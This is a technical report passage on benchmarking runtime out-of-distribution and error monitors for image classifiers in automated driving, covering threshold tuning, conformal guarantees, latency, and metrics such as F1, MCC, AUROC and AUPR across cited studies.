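A monitor that uses a network's values is limited by how informative those values are. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters by changing the classifier while keeping the monitors the same. They trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and the newer DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes through the data. They trained each network in three ways: without modifications, with randomly altered images, and with randomly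 altered images and also a varying learning rate. They saved the weights after every tenth pass and tested the softmax and OpenMax monitors on each saved version, using Tiny ImageNet as the out-of-distribution set.

The table shows the separation scores for the most accurate version from each run.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Plain | 86.1% | 0.805 | 0.808 |
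| VGG16 | Altered images | 91.2% | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| VGG16 | Altered images, varied rate | 92.0% | 0.814 | 0.840 |
| DenseNet | Plain | 89.8% | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| DenseNet | Altered images | 93.1% | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| DenseNet | Altered images, varied rate | 94.6% | 0.875 | 0.860 |

Across all the saved versions, the monitors' scores rose almost linearly with the classifier's accuracy. One exception was VGG16, which became slightly more accurate in its third run while the softmax score fell from 0.845 to 0.814. OpenMax beat softmax on five of the six classifiers but lost on the most accurate one, a DenseNet, so testing on that classifier alone would have reversed the ranking of the two monitors.

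The monitors also missed more outliers on the most accurate versions. Henriksson and colleagues suggest that these networks had begun to overfit, or adapt too closely to the training images, and had become overconfident on new ones. The overlap between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet probably contributed. OpenMax was at a further disadvantage because the researchers chose its parameters by trying 1,000 combinations on one saved version, then reused them for all the others.

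*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) extended the earlier study by adding ODIN, two Wide ResNet classifiers, and two more out-of-distribution sets (house numbers and random noise). Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the separation score varied by as much as 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on house numbers. Poor parameter settings cannot fully explain this variation, because it also affected softmax, which has no parameters to tune.

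The ranking again changed with the classifier. On house numbers, ODIN scored higher than softmax with DenseNet (0.972 to 0.953) but lower with the smaller Wide ResNet (0.835 to 0.888), even though the Wide ResNet was slightly more accurate. The choice of classifier also affects how much of the time the system can work. On a test set in which half the images were house numbers, with errors limited to 10% of accepted predictions, the system using ODIN could accept 55% of the images with DenseNet and 47% with the Wide ResNet.

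The most extreme result came from random noise, which ODIN separated almost perfectly from normal images with the smaller Wide ResNet (0.998) but not with VGG16 (0.055). The VGG16 score means that in about 94 of 100 pairs of a noise image and a real one, the noise looked more normal. Henriksson and colleagues explain that noise stimulated VGG16 more strongly than real images did. On this set, the classifier's accuracy was not a useful guide to how well a monitor would work.

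These experiments used the distribution-based oracle for the separation scores. With the error-based oracle, results should depend on the classifier at least as much, because changing the classifier also changes which alarms are correct. A result should therefore name both the monitor and the classifier, as in "ODIN on DenseNet-121", and a comparison of monitors should use the same classifier weights for every monitor.

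Testers can estimate how much a monitor's score varies between training runs by training the same architecture several times with different random starting values and fitting the monitor again each time. Suppose monitor A scores 0.86 and monitor B 0.84 on one classifier. If retraining shifts each score by 0.05 and B leads on two of five versions, the evidence for A is weak. A manufacturer with only one finished classifier can report the result for that version, but it should repeat the test after every update.

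### Measuring delay and memory

The relevant delay runs from the arrival of an image to the decision on whether to use its label. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds. To find the monitor's share of the delay, testers can time the classifier alone, then the classifier and monitor together, and subtract. The difference excludes any computation that the monitor reuses from the classifier. Outside-the-Box only compares values that the network has already computed, and Henzinger and colleagues measured less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. ODIN needs a forward pass through the network, a backward pass to find the direction of the pixel change, and a second forward pass, which together take roughly three times the computation of the classifier alone.

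All the monitors should run in the same software library. In the 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues ran ALOOC in Keras, Outside-the-Box in TensorFlow and ODIN in PyTorch, and the classifier itself took 7.0, 2.1 and 0.7 milliseconds per image respectively. The classifier was the same kind of small network each time, so the software probably accounts for most of this tenfold difference, and it will have affected the monitors' times too.

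Other details can distort the timing:

- A camera delivers images one at a time. Processing them in batches of 100 makes the time per image look shorter than it would be in a car.
- The first few images take longer while the software loads and prepares the network, which is why the test loop begins with unrecorded images.
- A graphics processor may return control to the program before it has finished. The test software has to wait for the result before it stops the clock.

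Testers should report a monitor's slowest times as well as its average. Suppose a camera delivers 30 images per second, or one every 33 milliseconds, and the monitor takes 10 milliseconds for 99% of images and 60 milliseconds for the rest. About once every three seconds, a decision arrives after the next image, even though the average time is only 10.5 milliseconds.

A monitor that reads only the input can run at the same time as the classifier. If the classifier takes 5 milliseconds and the monitor takes 8, the decision is ready after 8 milliseconds, as long as the computer can run both at full speed. If they run one after the other, it is ready after 13. Testers should measure the time with the arrangement that the vehicle will use.

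The fair measure of memory use is the peak during operation, with and without the monitor, because the size of the monitor's file is only a lower limit. Outside-the-Box with 43 classes, three boxes per class and 128 neurons stores 33,024 numbers, or about 132 kilobytes, regardless of the number of training images. ODIN stores almost nothing, but its backward calculation requires the computer to keep results from every layer of the network.

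### What the system does after an alarm

Discarding the prediction, as in the 2021 benchmark, is the easiest response to test because one image does not affect the next. The specification must still state what replaces the label. If the discarded label is for a traffic sign, the car can keep the current speed limit and try again with the next image. If a classifier labels every pixel, discarding the label "road" leaves an unknown patch ahead that the planning software must treat as either free or blocked.

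Handing over to the driver requires a different test. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of images, at 30 images per second, produces 18 false alarms per minute. If the system only discards the labels, this does little harm, because another image follows 33 milliseconds later, but no driver would accept 18 handovers per minute. The system therefore needs a rule for when to hand over, such as alarms on at least three of the last five images. If false alarms were independent, they would meet this rule in about 1 in 100,000 groups of five images, causing roughly one unnecessary handover per hour.

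False alarms on successive images are not independent, so the true number could be much higher. To measure it, testers should run unbroken video and count handovers instead of images with alarms. The rule also delays a correct alarm by at least two images, or 67 milliseconds, before the driver begins to react. Because the rule is part of the system under test, the specification should include it, along with how long the system waits before it resumes control.

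Observing the consequences of braking requires a simulator or a test track, because braking changes what the camera records next, and neither single images nor recorded video can show that change. An image benchmark can still record when the system would have braked and how long the brake command would have lasted.

The 2025 survey by Ferreira and colleagues lists responses that try to recover a usable answer. The system can remove fog from the image, switch to a backup sensor, or replace an uncertain choice between "car" and "truck" with the broader class "vehicle". A benchmark of such a response has to record the prediction before and after the recovery, and how long the recovery takes. It also needs a rule for scoring broader labels. If the true label is "speed limit 30" and the system outputs "speed limit, value unknown", the answer is correct but doesn't give the car a limit to follow,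 so testers should count it separately from exact labels and discarded ones.

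## Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor needs an alarm threshold before a vehicle can use it, and a bad choice can make a good monitor useless. Suppose a monitor gives every correct prediction a score below 0.5 and every classifier error a score between 0.6 and 0.9. Any threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 catches every error without a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.95 the monitor never raises an alarm, and at 0 it rejects nearly every prediction. A test that measures only how well the scores separate errors from correct predictions would give the monitor a perfect result in all three cases.

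In practice, a monitor's scores for correct and incorrect classifications overlap, so adjusting the threshold to miss fewer errors generally causes more false alarms. Testers choose the threshold using a tuning set that they keep separate from the final test images.

### The search and its objectives

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual search for a threshold. The tester runs the classifier and monitor on the tuning set, marks each prediction as right or wrong, and sorts the images by score. Each gap between neighbouring scores is a candidate threshold. The tester computes an objective at every candidate and keeps the candidate with the best result. A set of 5,000 images has at most 5,001 candidates, so a computer can try them all.

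The objective decides how the search trades errors against false alarms. Two common objectives combine recall with precision or with specificity, the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

g-mean = √(recall · specificity)

Another common rule takes the lowest threshold that still accepts 95% of correct predictions. It ignores the errors entirely.

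Suppose a tuning set has ten images and the classifier gets six wrong. The monitor gives the six errors scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and the four correct predictions scores of 0.80, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Threshold | Errors caught (of 6) | False alarms (of 4) | F1 | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 3 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.707 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 1 | 0.727 | 0.707 |
| 0.55 | 5 | 1 | 0.833 | **0.791** |
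| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 0.769 | 0.645 |
| 0.35 | 6 | 2 | **0.857** | 0.707 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 3 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 4 | 0.750 | 0 |

F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.35, where the monitor catches every error but rejects half the correct predictions. The g-mean is highest at 0.55. The 95% rule gives 0.82, because with only four correct predictions the monitor has to accept all of them.

F1 also depends on how common errors are in the tuning set. If each correct prediction in the example stood for ten images, the threshold with the best F1 would move from 0.35 to 0.82, while the threshold with the best g-mean would stay at 0.55. A tuning set of mostly errors has the opposite effect. If 90% of the tuning images are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9, which gives an F1 of 0.947. A monitor that catches 88% of the errors with no false alarms has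 a lower F1, 0.936. The g-mean of a monitor that rejects everything is always 0.

None of these objectives specifies how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) have the user specify this as *λ*, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. They apply it to an object detector, but the same reasoning works for a monitor. If the classifier is wrong with probability *p*, the expected loss, measured in false alarms, is 1 − *p* for raising an alarm and *λp* for staying silent, so the monitor should raise an alarm when *p* is at least 1/(1 + *λ*). With *λ* = 9, it should flag any prediction with at least a 10% chance of being wrong. The rule requires a score that is a reliable probability of error, which most monitor scores are not.

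### The experiment of Dang and colleagues

A developer usually chooses the threshold without knowing which threats the vehicle will meet. Dang and colleagues tested how much this matters. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ordinary data, with a DenseNet and a ResNet for each, and four monitoring methods: softmax confidence, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box. They counted each of the 24 combinations as a separate monitor and tested it against nine threats: three sets of new classes, three alterations (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three adversarial attacks. They used the error-based oracle.

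For every monitor and threat, the threshold was tuned separately on four sets of images. One contained only ordinary images. The other three added images of the tested threat, images of the other eight threats, or both. The final test always used separate ordinary images and separate images of the tested threat.

This gives 24 × 9 × 4 = 864 runs. Dang and colleagues first set the threshold using plain F1, and in 116 runs the monitor then rejected every test image. They attribute this to the unequal numbers of errors and correct predictions in the tuning sets. They then repeated all 864 runs with each of two other objectives, giving 1,728 outcomes. One objective was the g-mean. The other was F1 after oversampling, which repeats images from the smaller group to bring errors and correct predictions closer to balance.

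| Images in the tuning set | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary only | Better than adding the eight other threats when tuned with g-mean, worse when tuned with F1 |
| Ordinary and the tested threat | Best of the four |
| Ordinary and the eight other threats | No better than ordinary images alone, when each set uses its better objective |
| Ordinary, the tested threat and the eight others | No significant difference from leaving the tested threat out |

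Knowing the threat therefore helped only when the tuning set contained no other threats. Dang and colleagues recommend that developers who don't know the threat tune on ordinary images with the g-mean. In the final test, this gave better g-mean scores than tuning on the eight-threat set with F1, and the F1 scores did not differ significantly.

Tuning thresholds for F1 with oversampling gave higher recall than tuning for the g-mean, but lower precision and specificity. When the tuning set contained only ordinary images, thresholds tuned for the g-mean scored higher on F1 in the final test than those tuned for F1. With every tuning set, the 95% rule produced fewer false alarms than tuning for the g-mean, but also lower recall, F1 and g-mean.

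These comparisons use ranks, so they don't show how large the differences are. Dang and colleagues give full figures for one case, a Mahalanobis monitor on a CIFAR-10 ResNet attacked with FGSM. They chose this case because the tuning sets gave especially different results, so the gaps are larger than usual.

| Tuning set | Objective | Recall | Specificity | F1 | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
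| Ordinary | F1 | 0.971 | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.730 |
| Ordinary | G-mean | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.636 | 0.787 |
| With tested threat | F1 | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.636 | 0.787 |
| With tested threat | G-mean | 0.879 | 0.713 | 0.643 | 0.791 |
| With other threats | F1 | 0.937 | 0.649 | 0.629 | 0.780 |
| With other threats | G-mean | 0.613 | 0.843 | 0.589 | 0.719 |

The scores are the same in every row, and so is their separation (0.848). Only the threshold differs, yet the monitor misses 3% of the errors in the first row and 39% in the last.

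The last row is surprising, because the eight other threats included two more adversarial attacks. Dang and colleagues explain that such a mixed set spreads the scores out. Some altered images look very unusual but are still classified correctly, which pushes the g-mean threshold up. Other changes are barely visible and cause errors with ordinary scores, which pulls the F1 threshold down. They suggest, but did not test, that a narrower set of related threats might work better. For a car, that could mean tuning on rain and mist when the concern is fog.

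### How tuning on the tested threat inflates results

Tuning the threshold on half of the FGSM images and testing on the other half avoids reusing images, but it still assumes that the developer knew about the attack. In the case above, a monitor tuned this way for the g-mean would catch 88% of errors, compared with 61% if the developer had prepared for the eight other threats instead. The inflation isn't always so large. Tuning on ordinary images alone gave a g-mean of 0.787, almost the same as the 0.791 with the attack included.

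The same leak can occur through any setting of a monitor, such as ODIN's temperature. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, warned that tests with only two datasets, one normal and one abnormal, can give optimistic results. They added a third dataset so that the abnormal images used for tuning and for testing come from different sources. When they tested methods this way on realistic photographs, accuracy was low. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) used their scheme and found that the Mahalanobis detector's score varied a lot with the tuning dataset, and that no single tuning dataset was best for every test set.

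The problem remains in current benchmarks. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that performance varied widely with the dataset used for tuning, especially for detectors with many parameters. It proposes a tuning method that needs no collected out-of-distribution images. The method outperformed simpler substitutes on detectors with many parameters and matched them on detectors with few.

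Readers can often detect this leak from the published results:

- The method section mentions a "validation split" of each out-of-distribution set, or gives different settings for each threat.
- The false-alarm rate on the same ordinary images changes from threat to threat. A monitor with one threshold would reject, say, 4% of them whether the other half of the test set showed fog or night. If the table says 4% for fog and 11% for night, the threshold moved.
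- The paper reports the "best F1" for each threat without naming a tuning set. The authors probably searched for the threshold on the test images themselves.
- Recall is exactly 95% for every threat, which means that the authors set the threshold afterwards to reach it.

The last of these is a valid way to compare scores, but it doesn't tell a developer what threshold to use. To measure performance against an unforeseen threat, testers can tune on all the threats but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each threat. Also reporting the result when that threat is included in tuning shows how much the monitor's performance depends on tuning for it in advance.

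### Monitizer

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) describes a free tool that tunes and evaluates monitors. It comes with 19 monitors, nine datasets (including the German traffic signs) and 15 trained networks. The user must supply or select a network and a set of ordinary images. The tool can generate altered copies of these images using noise, blur, rotation, changes in brightness and contrast, or FGSM attacks.

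To tune a monitor with Monitizer, the user sets an objective by choosing which threats the monitor should detect and the minimum share of ordinary images it must accept, for example "detect blurred images but accept at least 70% of ordinary ones". Monitizer tries settings at random, on a regular grid, or by following the gradient of the objective. It compares them on validation images and reports results for each threat on separate test images. Because the monitor was tuned to detect the chosen threats, only the results for the other threats show how well it detects unexpected ones. Without an objective, Monitizer skips tuning and reports only how well each monitor's scores separate ordinary images from threats.

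Using random search, Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors on MNIST's handwritten digits to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of the digits.

| Monitor | Ordinary digits rejected | CIFAR-10 photographs rejected | Noisy digits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 29% | 99% | 29% |
| ODIN | 17% | 2% | 19% |
| Outside-the-Box | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Energy | 3% | 17% | 8% |

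The Gaussian monitor, which fits bell curves to the values inside the network, was the only one to detect the photographs. But it rejected noisy digits no more often than clean ones, so its 29% rejection rate on noise is just its false-alarm rate. The other three monitors were allowed to reject more digits than they did, which suggests that the random search stopped far from their best settings and that a poor search can make a monitor look weak. When Azeem and colleagues tuned for Japanese characters instead, the energy score did better than the Gaussian monitor on noisy, blurred and rotated digits. They had also switched the energy score to grid search, so the new objective may explain only part of the change.

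The tool automates the search, but the user still has to decide which threats matter, how many ordinary images the monitor may reject, and how strong the alterations should be. Anyone who adds an outside dataset also has to check it for known classes. Monitizer's standard evaluation uses the distribution-based oracle, so a user who wants to catch classifier errors has to program that objective.

Azeem and colleagues also found that the Mahalanobis monitor's performance depended on the hardware. It separated colour-inverted digits perfectly on a graphics processor, but on an ordinary processor its score fell to 0.12, far below chance. The covariance matrix calculation had greatly amplified rounding differences of about one in a million. Testers should therefore tune and test a monitor on the type of processor that the vehicle will use.

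### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on the tuning set may give more on new images. Conformal prediction methods correct for this without assuming any particular distribution of scores. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the standard formula. To keep the false-alarm rate at *α*, the developer scores *N* inputs that the monitor should accept and sets the threshold at the ⌈(1 − *α*)(*N* + 1)⌉-th smallest score.

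With 199 correct predictions and *α* = 5%, the threshold is the 190th smallest score. If a new correct prediction comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 places in the ranking. Only ten of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/200. The same method can limit missed errors if the developer calibrates on classifier errors. With 199 errors, a monitor that raises an alarm at or above the tenth smallest score misses at most 5% of new errors on average. But a good classifier makes few errors, so collecting 199 takes many labelled images.

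The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) explain that the true false-alarm rate for one particular set follows a beta distribution. They confirmed this with 53 calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each. In the example with 199 images, the true rate would usually lie between 2% and 8%; with 10,000 images, between about 4.6% and 5.4%.

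A developer who has only one calibration set may want more certainty about the false-alarm rate. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below the target with a stated probability. With 199 images, moving the threshold from the 190th to the 195th score makes it about 97% certain that the rate is below 5%, but the monitor then misses more errors.

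Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, compared a conformal threshold with an F1-tuned one on a simulated robot. The monitor had to recognise from camera images when the robot reached a goal. The conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. Their method takes one calibration score from each run rather than from each frame. Developers of automotive monitors could likewise take one score from each drive.

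A developer may care more about the error rate among accepted predictions. Gogulapati (2026) certified thresholds for this error rate in *ShiftGuard*, using a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.9% accuracy. The procedure fixes 21 candidate thresholds for each score before looking at the calibration labels. For each candidate, it counts the accepted images and the errors among them, then computes an upper limit on the true error rate. It picks the candidate that accepts the most images among those whose limit is below the target. Because the study examined 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, Gogulapati made each limit strict enough for all 315 to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

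With 1,000 calibration images and a target error rate of 5%, the chosen threshold for softmax entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) accepted 846 images, 15 of them wrong, which gave an upper limit of 4.0% on the error rate. On 10,000 test images, the system accepted 85% of predictions, and 2.1% of those were wrong. With 250 calibration images, it could accept only 71%, because under this correction a threshold must accept at least 171 calibration images, even with no errors, before the upper limit falls below 5%. A score based on distance inside the network couldn't meet the target at all with 250 images. The experiment covered one training run and no altered images.

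### When the guarantee fails

All these guarantees assume that the vehicle's images come from the same source as the calibration images. To measure what happens on the road when this assumption fails, Taylor and colleagues set an object detector's confidence threshold so that it should miss at most 20% of objects. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. It missed 25% in fog with a single threshold for all bad weather.

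Calibrating separately for each condition restored the limit, but at night the detector then reported between 43 and 117 nonexistent objects per image. The vehicle would also have to identify the current condition, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog. A monitor's threshold has the same difficulty, because fog changes the scores of both correct and incorrect predictions.

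A change in the mix of classes is enough to break the guarantee, even if each sign looks the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed this by resampling medical test images to change the class proportions. Suppose a traffic-sign monitor raises false alarms on 2% of motorway signs and 17% of city signs. If 80% of the calibration images show motorway signs, the overall rate is 5%. In a city where the proportions are reversed, it is 14%. Calibrating each class separately can help. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) did this for the position of detected objects in three driving datasets. The error margins contained the true position more often, and they hardly grew.

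A developer can correct a threshold with new calibration images, but this doesn't fix a score that no longer ranks errors above correct predictions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that rejecting predictions by confidence fell further short of the best possible selection as conditions moved further from the training data. In such conditions, a developer can meet a strict error limit only by also rejecting a large share of the correct predictions.

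Some guarantees allow for limited changes in conditions. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) uses unlabelled images from new conditions to certify a threshold for them, or declines to certify one. It assumes that no kind of image becomes more than *B* times as common as in the calibration data, and that an image of a given kind is as likely to cause an error as before. If 2% of the calibration images show fog and the car enters a fog bank, foggy images become 50 times as common, so *B* must be at least 50. If the calibration data contain no fog, no value of *B* is large enough. Developers can therefore guarantee a false-alarm rate for the conditions they have sampled, but they can only test the finished threshold against threats they have not sampled, using as many different ones as possible.

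## Scoring alarms on labelled images

After fixing the threshold, testers run the system on the final test images and count the true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). Every score for a single threshold is calculated from these four counts. The formulas work with any oracle, but in most examples below, an alarm is correct if the classifier's prediction was wrong.

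| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of correct predictions does the monitor reject? |
| Missed-detection rate | FN / (FN + TP) | What share of errors does it let through? |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of errors does it catch? |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of its alarms fall on errors? |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all images | What share of its decisions are right? |
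| F1 | 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN) | Are precision and recall both high? |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | How closely do alarms and errors go together? |

The first four measures are misleading when reported alone. A monitor that always raises an alarm has a recall of 1 and a missed-detection rate of 0, while one that never does has no false alarms. A monitor whose only alarm in a test is on an error has a precision of 1.

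### How the frequency of errors changes the scores

Precision depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If the monitor has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, and a share *π* of predictions are errors, then

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

The table shows results on three sets of 100,000 images for an example monitor that catches 90% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct predictions.

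| Classifier errors | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (50%) | 45,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 95% | 92.5% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% | 94.9% | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 95.0% | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The monitor separates errors from correct predictions equally well in all three rows. Precision falls from 95% to under 2% only because the mix of images changes. Accuracy rises slightly, but this is not evidence that the monitor is useful, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.9% on the last set.

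A camera that delivers 30 frames per second produces 1,800 images per minute. If the classifier gets 0.1% of them wrong, it makes fewer than two errors per minute, while a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 90 false alarms. For half the alarms to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. The same problem occurs in medicine, where *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) warns that a low false-positive rate can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms when the disease is rare.

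Testers can still use a test set with many errors, which they need to measure recall. They should then put the recall and false-alarm rate measured for each threat into the formula, along with the error frequency they expect on the road. This works only if the two rates are the same on the road as in the test.

### F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

F1 treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which seldom matches how harmful they are. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) compared five thresholds on 2,000 test cases, a tenth of them positive, and assigned a missed case 20 times the cost of a false alarm. The threshold chosen for the best F1 caught 78% of the positive cases and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the negative ones. It had the highest F1 (0.738) but also the highest cost, 473.5 per 1,000 cases. The threshold chosen for the lowest cost caught 92%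 of the positive cases and raised false alarms on 13.3% of the negative ones. Its cost was 279.5 per 1,000 cases, and its F1 was 0.591.

Papers also compute F1 in different ways. In the 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, ODIN has an F1 of 0.80 for detecting CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial snow. Its recall is 0.19 and its precision 0.29, so the formula above gives 0.23. The published figure matches an average of the F1 scores for images to reject and images to accept, weighted by the number of images in each group. Another monitor rejected every image in this test and had a precision of 0.14, so about 86% of the images should have been accepted. ODIN's high F1 came mostly from accepting those images, while its MCC was 0.14.

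MCC runs from −1, when every decision is wrong, to 1, when every decision is right. A monitor that raises alarms at random scores about 0. Ferreira and colleagues chose it as their main score because it is high only when a monitor does well on all four outcomes. An equivalent formula, which *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) derives, shows how it depends on the mix of images:

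MCC = (recall − false-alarm rate) · √(errors · correct predictions / (alarms · accepted predictions)).

When errors are rare, false alarms quickly increase the total number of alarms and shrink the square root. Suppose a second monitor catches 85% of errors with no false alarms. Recall minus the false-alarm rate is 0.85 for both monitors, but with 1% errors the second has an MCC of 0.92 and the first 0.36. In 100,000 images, the second monitor misses 50 more errors and avoids 4,950 false alarms. It is the better choice only if a missed error is less than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and MCC does not measure how bad each mistake is. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* recommends expected cost instead, which multiplies the frequency of each kind of mistake by its cost and adds the results. Testers who don't know the costs can report the break-even ratio, here 99, and let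 readers judge.

Tuning a monitor's alarm threshold by F1 or MCC gets worse as errors become rarer. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) lowered the frequency of the event to predict from one in a hundred to one in a million. In one of the settings studied, the threshold with the best F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99, and the one with the best MCC moved almost identically. A monitor tuned this way would raise fewer and fewer alarms as the classifier improved, however serious a missed error would be.

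MCC is also undefined when the test set contains no errors or no correct predictions, or when the monitor rejects everything or nothing (*The Dutch Draw*, 2022). The denominator is then zero, and software often prints 0, which looks like the result of a random monitor. This probably happened in the 2021 benchmark. For rotated CIFAR-10 images, ALOOC has a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.71, a false-alarm rate of 0 and an MCC of 0. These values are consistent only if the set had virtually no images to accept, in which case neither the MCC nor the false-alarm rate is meaningful.

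### Areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves

The scores so far describe one threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUROC) is the "separation score" of earlier sections. It answers the question of how well the monitor ranks errors above correct predictions. If *S*⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen error and *S*⁻ that of a randomly chosen correct prediction, then, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) writes it,

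AUROC = P(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ P(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻).

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Testers usually compute the area under it (AUPR or AUPRC) as average precision:

AP = Σ_*j* (*R_j* − *R*_(*j*−1)) · *P_j*,

where *R_j* and *P_j* are the recall and precision when the monitor rejects every image down to the *j*-th highest score. This area answers a different question, namely how many of the alarms are justified, averaged over all levels of recall.

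The ten-image tuning set from the previous section has six errors and four correct predictions, which form 24 pairs of one error and one correct prediction. The error has the higher score in 20 of these pairs, so AUROC is 20/24 = 0.83. The average precision is 0.90. If each correct prediction were counted ten times, AUROC would still be 0.83, but the average precision would fall to 0.64.

A random monitor has an AUROC of 0.5 on any test set, but its average precision is roughly the share of errors in the set. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, random scoring had an average precision of 0.512 on a balanced set and 0.011 on a set with 1% positives. An average precision of 0.3 could therefore be excellent or worse than chance, depending on the share of errors.

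Many papers prefer AUPR when errors are rare. The 2025 survey by Ferreira and colleagues calls it better than AUROC when the two groups differ greatly in size. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this advice. They show that the two areas can be written as

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *π*) · E[FPR(*t*) / P(score > *t*)],

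where FPR(*t*) is the false-alarm rate at threshold *t*, and the average E runs over thresholds equal to the scores of the errors. The main difference is the division by P(score > *t*), the share of images that would cause an alarm. That share is small at high thresholds, so false alarms there count for more. If a developer corrects one pair of neighbouring images that the monitor ranked in the wrong order, AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair is, but AUPRC rises more if the pair has high scores.

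This emphasis is often wrong for a safety monitor, because the images with the highest scores cause alarms anyway, whereas the errors a monitor misses have low scores. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on how harmful each of the two mistakes is relative to the other, not on how rare the positive cases are. They also prove that AUPRC can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive, and selecting models by AUPRC improved the ranking in the first group and worsened it in the second. A developer who selects a monitor by AUPRC could likewise get one that ranks images better in fog, where the classifier makes many errors, but worse on clear days.

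Most of the area measured by AUROC comes from thresholds nobody would use. At 30 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means nearly two false alarms a minute. Thresholds with lower false-alarm rates all lie in the leftmost thousandth of the ROC plot, so they can change the area by at most 0.001. Two monitors could therefore both have an AUROC of 0.95 even if one caught 60% of errors and the other 5% at the only thresholds a driver would tolerate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of anomaly detectors for systems trained by trial and error, found three detectors with a useful AUROC on some anomalies but poor results at a single working threshold.

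Chicco and Jurman (2023) argue that the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* favours AUROC because it stayed almost constant as the share of positive cases changed, while most other scores moved. This consistency helps in comparing how well two monitors rank images in test sets with different shares of errors, but it also means that AUROC cannot show how many needless alarms a driver will get.

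A common compromise is to measure one kind of mistake while holding the other at 5%. Papers use the name FPR95 for two such measurements. In *OOD-RL-Bench* it is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* it is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector accepts when its false-alarm rate is 5%, which this report calls a missed-detection rate. AUPR also has two versions, one with the normal images as the positive class and one with the unusual images, and *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) calculates both. Testers should write out what they measured, not just give the abbreviation.

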